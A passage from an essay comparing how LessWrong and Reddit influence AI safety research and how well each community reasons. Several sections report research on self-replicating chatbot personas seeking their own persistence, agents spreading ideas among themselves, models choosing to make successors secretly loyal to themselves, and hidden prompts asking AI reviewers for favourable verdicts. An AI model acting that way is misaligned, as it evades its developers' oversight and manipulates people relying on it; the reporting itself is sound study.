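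They asked each model to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2. Their measure was the rating for the awakened identity minus the average rating for the other six.

| Model, without the persona's prompt | Preference for the awakened identity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o trained by the researchers | +0.88 |
| GPT-4o trained on the persona's own choices | +1.38 |

A version of Meta's Llama trained on the same conversations moved only from +0.25 to +0.42. In another test, the original persona tried to tell its own answers from those of its GPT-4o successor, with both using the persona's prompt. It was right in 29 of 50 trials (58%), which is close to guessing, but with so few trials its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%.

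*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how ideas spread between AI agents with no people involved. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or AI supremacy. Harmless causes generally spread more easily than harmful ones, and a short warning made agents almost immune. When the researchers used a language model to improve the persuasive prompts over many rounds, the prompts kept drifting towards talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever the cause.

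Much of that vocabulary also appears in the Reddit manifestos. This could mean that language models have a built-in tendency to link such themes with spreading an idea, which would explain why so many users got similar personas. But Kimi K2.5, the model that rewrote the prompts, is from 2026, so it may have learned some of the vocabulary from Spiral posts.

### Who observed, who interpreted and who got the credit

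Reddit users supplied the observations in this case and, in a sense, a technique, since researchers took a persona's prompt from Reddit and experimented on it. The case also provides good evidence for the third degree. *Persona self replication experiment* states that researchers had discussed the idea of self-copying personas before, but that the 2025 wave "brought it into the spotlight", both as an event and through Lopez's analysis.

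They interpreted the personas as conscious and deserving of rights, but the researchers didn't adopt that conclusion. Lopez took the possibility seriously because she already thought that a model that learns to predict people's writing may end up modelling their goals and feelings. The fourth degree would require something like a researcher who had dismissed AI consciousness until a user's argument on Reddit changed their mind.

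Lopez received most of the credit. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, which drew on a report in *Rolling Stone*, credits her with identifying "something she calls Spiralism". *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) cites her for observing that the spiral had become the movement's central image. Of the people who had posted those spirals for months, only one is named, a Reddit user whose caption Lopez quotes at the top of her post.

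That is fair for the analysis, since Lopez did the collecting and saw the pattern. Leaving out names also protects people who may have been ill at the time. Zhu and colleagues similarly summarised Reddit posts instead of quoting them in full. But these practices make it hard for readers to tell how much a general community contributed to the research.

### A second route, through training data

People on Reddit can also affect AI research without any researcher reading what they write, because companies train models on it. Their votes have also helped determine which other web pages are used for training. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma.

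Members of r/counting, a subreddit where people count upwards together, one number per comment, unknowingly gave LessWrong researchers a puzzle. In early 2023, two researchers asked GPT-3 to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute". The word was the username of someone on r/counting. It appeared so often that it got its own entry in the model's vocabulary, but it apparently appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn what to do with it.

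Lopez found that many Spiral manifestos were explicitly meant to get their ideas into the next generation of models, and she recommended that AI companies remove such text from their training data. But training on these posts can't have caused the original wave. One commenter pointed out that the training data for the models involved was collected before the posts began in April.

Sydney may be a better example. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes calling up the persona in newer models by putting "You are Sydney" in the instructions. The study generated 378 texts with each of 12 models, most of them trained after the Bing episode. The resulting character may not closely match the original, because the internet now contains so much commentary on Sydney as well as real conversations. Users who posted their chats in 2023 helped shape the character, as did the journalists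 and LessWrong members who discussed those chats.

A small amount of text may be enough to affect what chatbots say. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* gives the example of a fake eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told people the condition was real. A chatbot that searches the web could have found the papers directly, so this doesn't prove that the models had learned about the condition in training.

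*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of the general idea. The researchers trained four small language models from scratch and changed only what the training text contained about AI. The first got ordinary web text. The second got web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with stories about menacing non-human minds. The other two got ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

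The researchers then gave each model questions with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, inspired by AI 2027, an AI is asked to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations like those in the invented documents | Other situations |
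|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they also helped in situations the documents hadn't covered. Removing talk about AI also helped, but less. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the filtered model wasn't just guessing.

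The difference persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out of a model. So the results don't support a simple rule against writing about dangerous AI.

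These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and training cost too much for the researchers to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance. The experiment also tested writing about AI in general, using invented documents that imitated research papers, news articles, textbooks and science fiction, so it doesn't show what a few thousand Reddit posts would do. If talk about AI affects how models behave, that talk includes LessWrong's own posts. Many of the questions came from safety writing, and the researchers list technical work on scheming AI among the things that models read in training.

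### Arguments from outside

None of these cases shows a lay argument changing a research conclusion. The closest is probably the critic whose argument led Lopez to soften her claim about parasites, but that critic was a LessWrong commenter whose background isn't clear. The person who had been through a manic episode also influenced Lopez, who later said she expected the typical case to be a milder version of theirs, but she drew on their experience rather than an argument.

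Newcomers to LessWrong did lead the site to change its rules in 2023, but mainly by turning up in large numbers.

A more promising example is "the void", a long essay by nostalgebraist about how a chatbot's character comes partly from what people have written about AI. It appeared on Tumblr, a general blogging site, and LessWrong's *LLM Personas* page lists a June 2025 link post to it with 408 points. Tice and colleagues name nostalgebraist among the writers who heavily influenced their interest in the subject and parts of their experiment. So an argument from a general platform helped draw researchers' attention to a question. But nostalgebraist was already well known on LessWrong, so this is only weak evidence that an unknown Tumblr user could have done the same.

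The same acknowledgements thank EleutherAI, which began on a public Discord server, for open-source work that made it easier to train models from scratch. A community anyone could join therefore influenced the research indirectly, though here, too, the people who did the work had become researchers along the way.

These examples can't show how common such influence is, because they include only cases that somebody on the research side noticed and mentioned. A fairer test would take a random sample of Alignment Forum posts and record how many link to Reddit or Discord, and whether each link leads to an observation, a method or an argument. It would miss researchers who read r/ChatGPT and never mention it. Somebody could test for the fourth degree by collecting the posts in which LessWrong users, as is customary there, announce that they have changed their minds, and checking whom they credit.

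Researchers are likely to take up more observations than arguments from general communities. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and they will run into behaviour that a small team of testers never sees. A person needs no background reading to notice that a chatbot has started praising everything. An argument about AI, however, has to be new to people who have spent years on the subject, and LessWrong's moderators reject many first posts that repeat old arguments.

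Researchers could also interview community members. One commenter on Lopez's post had expected interviews with Spiralists and was surprised to find none. Lopez agreed that interviews would be very helpful.

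## Do the researcher forums reason better?

LessWrong exists to improve reasoning, so its members have some grounds to expect better thinking about AI there than on Reddit. The argument for that view goes roughly like this:

1. Members mostly follow the site's stated norms, such as giving probabilities and admitting mistakes.
2. Votes and moderation reward sound reasoning.
3. The entry filter keeps out error more than it keeps out dissent.
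4. So members' conclusions are more reliable than those of general-audience communities.

### Keeping to the norms

Members follow the norms in some threads, such as the one in which Adele Lopez softened her claim about parasitic personas. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks it is among the best communities in the world at distinguishing "if X, then Y" from "X and Y". For example, a reader who replies that AI progress isn't slowing down hasn't disputed the claim that if it slows down, governments will have time to agree on rules.

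Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who posts on LessWrong, reports that members regularly make a closely related mistake. When he writes that something might help the world handle AI, or that a good outcome requires it, he reliably gets replies objecting that it isn't enough by itself, which he never claimed. Usually nobody points out the mistake, and the fallacious comments may get many upvotes. He deals with this by opening a post with a warning that the idea won't save the world on its own, which he estimates prevents about three quarters of such replies.

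Habryka and Critch are both relying on impressions rather than counts. Some norms are also easier to imitate than to follow. Anyone can attach "60%" to a hunch, and one critic of AI 2027 complained that a bad numerical model seems more rigorous than a purely verbal argument would.

### What votes reward

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, gave an example that supports both sides. Yudkowsky had replied to one of his posts with a comment that began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Its Alignment Forum score was only 1, which Kulveit took as a sign that experienced members had downvoted it. If so, they had downvoted the site's founder for being dismissive. Kulveit then linked to the comment during an argument on Twitter, and its score rose, he thought mostly for tribal reasons.

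Voters can reward sound reasoning only if they can recognise it. Someone commenting on *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review* doubted that typical commenters on either site know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper's details. Another member complained that people read most posts within a few days or not at all, whereas citations to an academic paper build up over years.

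Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, suspects that people were looking for reasons to ignore a result of his that made disaster seem less likely. He proved that a certain kind of AI agent, if set to be cautious enough, wouldn't try to kill everyone. The proof relies on unrealistic assumptions and nobody could build the agent as described, but he thought most safety researchers would have called such a theorem impossible. His Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment when he described the episode. Habryka replied that the paper was very dense, and that equally dense papers with gloomier results get ignored too. Somebody could check this by comparing the scores of hopeful and gloomy papers of similar difficulty.

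### Error and dissent

Most of the rejected posts in LessWrong's public log broke the rule against LLM-written text, and few readers would miss them. The site also allows a lot of criticism of itself. A member who wanted to debate its norms with outsiders posted a 27,000-word compilation of a Twitter argument about LessWrong's faults on the site.

Even a fairly accurate filter blocks some sound objections, though. Suppose 100 newcomers each post an objection to something most members believe, and 5 of the objections are sound. If moderators and voters stop 90% of the unsound posts and 40% of the sound ones, about 10 unsound posts and 3 sound ones get through. The share of sound posts rises from 5% to about 24%, but the community loses two of the five objections that could have corrected its view.

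A case on the EA Forum, which uses the same software, suggests how this might happen. After a run of downvotes, a user who doubted that human-level AI was near could post only one comment a day. The user said one of the downvoted comments had pointed out a methodological error that the research institute responsible later acknowledged. Another member replied that downvoters often object to bad reasoning, not just the conclusion, but conceded that people do downvote those they see as outsiders. The same member thought LessWrong might do better, because unpopular comments there often get upvotes along with disagreement votes. Comparing how closely the two scores correlate on each site could test this.

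No log records the people who decide not to post at all.

### Hadfield-Menell and Habryka

In 2026 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the computer scientist behind the off-switch game, wrote on Twitter that LessWrong's alignment community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His first example was an economist who had posted a theoretical paper on LessWrong. By his account, readers only attacked its assumptions, and the economist apparently never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't name the economist, so Habryka couldn't check the story and suspected something was missing.

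That work was Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CIRL), from a 2016 paper he wrote with Stuart Russell and others. It models a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does. While the robot is unsure of the goal, it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. A common objection on LessWrong is that this reason disappears once the robot has learned all it can.

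Hadfield-Menell did not dispute the objection. He had never claimed that CIRL solved alignment, and meant it as a precise language for describing and comparing alignment problems. But for ten years, he said, people from LessWrong came to his lab and approached him at conferences to persuade him that it wasn't a solution. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong would have a similar experience.

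Habryka answered that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, and that he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. Russell, by far the better-known author, had publicly promoted CIRL as an approach to building safe AI, so people responded to that. Hadfield-Menell had never commented on LessWrong, and Habryka thought that if he had, people would have engaged with him in depth and quickly changed their minds.

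They also disagreed about how to read research. Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge his idea by what the paper claimed, as reviewers do when they don't know who wrote it. Habryka said he would use everything available, including books, talks and tweets. Hadfield-Menell's rule makes sense for checking the mathematics, but Habryka's makes more sense for deciding whether AI companies should build systems this way, because that also depends on what the idea's advocates recommend.

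Russell's public statements don't excuse every misreading. Hadfield-Menell pointed to a 2018 workshop paper critical of CIRL, which Habryka had cited as an example of serious engagement. The workshop paper was responding to one of Hadfield-Menell's earlier papers, not to anything Russell had said in public. Hadfield-Menell said it implied that his paper hadn't considered what happens when a robot has the wrong model of human preferences, although his paper had analysed exactly this.

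Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at Russell's centre in Berkeley, gave probably the fairest account. He agreed that Hadfield-Menell hadn't made his case on LessWrong and that Russell had described CIRL differently. But he thought LessWrong's engagement, though plentiful, wasn't good, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. He thought someone might have fixed much of this with about 25 hours of work, by using CIRL to analyse proposals that LessWrong members already cared about. Chan added that academic reviewers had often made the same mistake, rejecting papers in this line of work for lacking a new algorithm.

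Habryka also conceded some points. During the argument, another researcher showed him something he had missed in the off-switch paper, and he accepted that Hadfield-Menell's own view of CIRL had received little attention. This change of mind came from a private conversation, after more than 50 hours of study.

Many of the encounters Hadfield-Menell described happened outside LessWrong, so the dispute is weak evidence about the site's comment threads. It is better evidence about who avoids posting there, because he is an expert who took its members' central worry seriously before most academics did, and he decided not to post because of how he expected them to respond.

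### Comments, votes and peer review

Cohen has also argued that comment sections and vote totals can't replace peer review, in which a journal or conference asks experts to assess a paper before accepting it. He offered several possible reasons:

- Commenters often aren't experts.
- They can't stop publication, so authors needn't take their objections seriously.
- If an author and a critic are still arguing six replies deep, the post simply stands, and hardly anyone reads the argument.
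- Members take some claims for granted that nobody has defended to the satisfaction of outsiders.

He didn't claim to know which of these mattered. He mainly argued that nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review after many people tried hard to find the best way of establishing facts together, so a small community that thinks it has found something better is probably wrong. He accepted that researchers should investigate unreviewed ideas, but thought governments and funders shouldn't rely on them.

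Cohen gave an example of an idea he thought had spread too easily. Peer-reviewed work, including his own, argues that some advanced AI systems trained by reward would probably kill everyone under certain conditions. He knew of no such work on systems trained to imitate people, but he thought many safety researchers had come to believe the same about them. He thought this happened because researchers read a suggestive post and call the idea worth looking into, others hear this often enough to find it plausible, and then somebody builds on it.

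*Disciplined iconoclasm*, a piece on a mirror of the EA Forum, cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the similar view that academic publishing subjects ideas to scrutiny that blogs and forums don't provide. The piece also expresses a wish for academia to be cheaper and more accessible.

Peer review has its own problems, especially in computer science. Reviewing is unpaid and difficult, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that overworked academics increasingly hand it to ChatGPT. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that ask an AI reviewer for a favourable verdict.

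A formal paper doesn't guarantee an independent check either. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and one person classified all the papers. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

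Supporters of the forums also point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Habryka has also complained that journals are slow, and he added that their rejections are private and often confused. On LessWrong, critics reply in public and anyone can judge their objections. One participant in the Twitter argument thought this criticism was unfair to machine learning, where authors get feedback within about a month.

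The forums' other defence is that they took risks from advanced AI seriously when academics wouldn't. David Krueger, an AI professor, recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Hadfield-Menell said that people in his own field engaged only superficially with his work because it cited Bostrom. In this case, letting conventional reviewers decide what was worth studying would have delayed research that many universities now want to do.

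That is a good argument for having a place to discuss unreviewed ideas, but it doesn't address Cohen's point about relying on them. A commenter can raise a fatal objection within an hour, but the author can ignore it, whereas an academic editor can insist on an answer. Peer review has a clear advantage here, at least when the reviewer is competent and has read the paper.

### Shared assumptions

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible), the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

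Their paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads forums about AI, is led by those discussions to a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Each step makes the next more likely. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where several of the researchers worked, members' positions in industry, universities and policy organisations give the community continuing influence over how people discuss AI.

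In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some people on the forums had suggested playing down a project's links to effective altruism. She contrasted this with the disclosures people expect when an industry funds research.

The study explains how beliefs spread in the community, but not whether they are true, since clubs and forums can spread true ideas just as well as false ones. The researchers also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Their own paper appeared in a special journal issue whose contributors reviewed each other's work, a process one editor described to Hendrix as "supportive." The editors said other venues had resisted papers about power in AI, and LessWrong members give a similar reason for avoiding academic journals.

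Transformer describes the social side of this insularity. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have friends, colleagues or partners at the organisations they study or depend on for money. The foundation Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article argues that groupthink can pass for truth in such a small circle. It also reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability, who rarely take part in mainstream conferences, keep reinventing existing methods.

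Insularity matters even if every member reasons carefully, because people who read the same essays may make the same mistakes. Suppose n people estimate something, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Averaging their answers is only as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. For 100 people, that is about 17 independent answers if r is 0.05, and about 3 if r is 0.3.

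A less careful crowd could therefore have a more accurate average. As an invented example, if Reddit users' errors had twice the variance of LessWrong members' but a correlation of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the variance of their average would be about 60% lower. Reddit users may also share many mistakes, since they often read the same headlines, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation in either place. But the calculation shows how the first three steps of the argument for LessWrong could all be true and the conclusion still false.

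### Track records

The obvious way to find out is to compare how accurate each community's predictions have been. r/singularity holds an annual thread in which members predict when human-level AI, superintelligence and the singularity will arrive. LessWrong members have also made many forecasts, often with probabilities. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy score for either community as a whole, or an audit that compares them.

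The nearest thing to a test of this is about COVID-19. Some LessWrong members take pride in the site having spotted the pandemic early. The EA Forum user who fell under the comment limit reviewed the posts and called this a myth. Shops in several North American cities had sold out of masks in January 2020, before LessWrong's first post about the virus. In polls from late January, 37% of people were already very concerned, but the first really urgent warning the user could find on LessWrong was from 28 February.

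Other people disputed the audit. One accused its author of selecting one-sided evidence and mentioned early warnings elsewhere, including a forecast from 24 January. Another said that members' willingness to act set LessWrong apart, since one had made a 700% profit by betting that the virus would be serious. A third accepted that virologists and people who stockpile for disasters had done at least as well, but thought LessWrong had still been far ahead of most of the public.

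Much of this disagreement is about whom to compare LessWrong with. Nobody polled its members in January 2020, so the audit had to compare a handful of their posts with surveys of the public. The polls are also hard to interpret, because people told the same pollsters that they were worried about Ebola and Zika, though less so.

Claims about AI can be even harder to score. *The AI people have been right a lot*, an EA Forum post, credits those who worried early with a good record. One sceptic replied that films such as *The Terminator* had made dangerous AI a familiar idea long before. Paying attention to a risk early is valuable, but it isn't the same as correctly predicting how it will develop.

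*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* revisits Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, a list that LessWrong's moderators recommend to newcomers. A reader objected that the post's interpretation of one item was wrong and that nobody knew whether Claude really had the preference the post attributed to it. People can't score a prediction if they can't agree on what it meant or on what has happened since.

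### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give both communities the same precise questions on the same day and score their answers by the same rule. One large forecasting tournament that covered AI, for example, stopped taking updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. A Reddit user who made better forecasts in January 2023 might have done so only because they had tried ChatGPT.

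The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster says 60%, and another says it is certain.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
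| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The careful forecaster does better on average, but the overconfident one wins on any single question 60% of the time. The careful forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 24 independent questions like this. Questions about AI aren't independent, because one breakthrough can settle several, so a real test would need more questions.

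This is especially a problem for forecasts from the past few years, because a community that always expects AI to arrive soon will score well while progress is fast, whether or not it has good reasons. The test should therefore include questions on which optimism about AI would lead to the wrong answer, such as whether a promised product will miss its launch date.

The predictions on r/singularity are also often single dates without probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. The share of members who name a year before 2030 can't serve as the community's probability, because it measures how much members disagree, not how unsure each of them is. The comparison would also have to be between two crowds, because a crowd's average is usually more accurate than a typical member's prediction. Comparing r/singularity's average with one LessWrong post would be unfair to LessWrong.

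Forecasts cover only some kinds of reasoning. Matt Brooks collected every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and 2025 to test methods that include having AI grade the quality of reasoning. Researchers could have AI grade posts from LessWrong and r/singularity too, after removing names and scores. But an AI grader might give posts high grades just for being long and including probabilities, so researchers would have to check that it could spot a bad argument written in LessWrong's style.

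### Selection and design

Even if LessWrong did better on such a test, its rules might not be the reason. The site attracts people who enjoy long arguments and often work with computers, and they might reason just as well on Reddit.

The Twitter dispute is slight evidence that the setting matters. Habryka spent over an hour writing a summary that conceded several points, and Hadfield-Menell refused to read it because it began by disputing a claim about academic norms. They ended up accusing each other of bad faith. Both have spent years in communities with demanding standards, and neither seems to have been at his best. Habryka thinks discussion goes better in writing and in public, but Twitter is both written and public. On the other hand, they were arguing about an old grievance, which might have gone badly anywhere.

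Critch thinks that LessWrong has become noticeably more welcoming since GPT-4 came out and the site added agreement votes. The new votes could be the reason, but many new people also joined over the same period. A better comparison might be with r/slatestarcodex, a subreddit for readers of Scott Alexander's blog, many of whom also use LessWrong. Researchers could compare how often people who write on both sites give probabilities or admit mistakes on each. Even then, people may save their more careful thoughts for LessWrong.

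An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would recruit volunteers from LessWrong and r/singularity and ask them for forecasts on the same questions. They would then randomly assign half of each group to discuss the questions on a private site with LessWrong's rules and half to one with Reddit's, and ask for new forecasts afterwards. The difference in accuracy between the two communities' first forecasts would measure selection. If forecasts then improved more under one set of rules, the difference in improvement would be an effect of design. The herding studies have already shown that researchers can run randomised experiments on working forums.

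An experiment with a few weeks of discussion would still miss the important effect that a site's rules have on its membership over several years. Someone who likes quick jokes will probably leave LessWrong, and someone who wants to argue about a probability for three days won't find Reddit's front page very useful. Hadfield-Menell stayed away because of the replies he expected, so an experiment that recruited volunteers from LessWrong would never include him.
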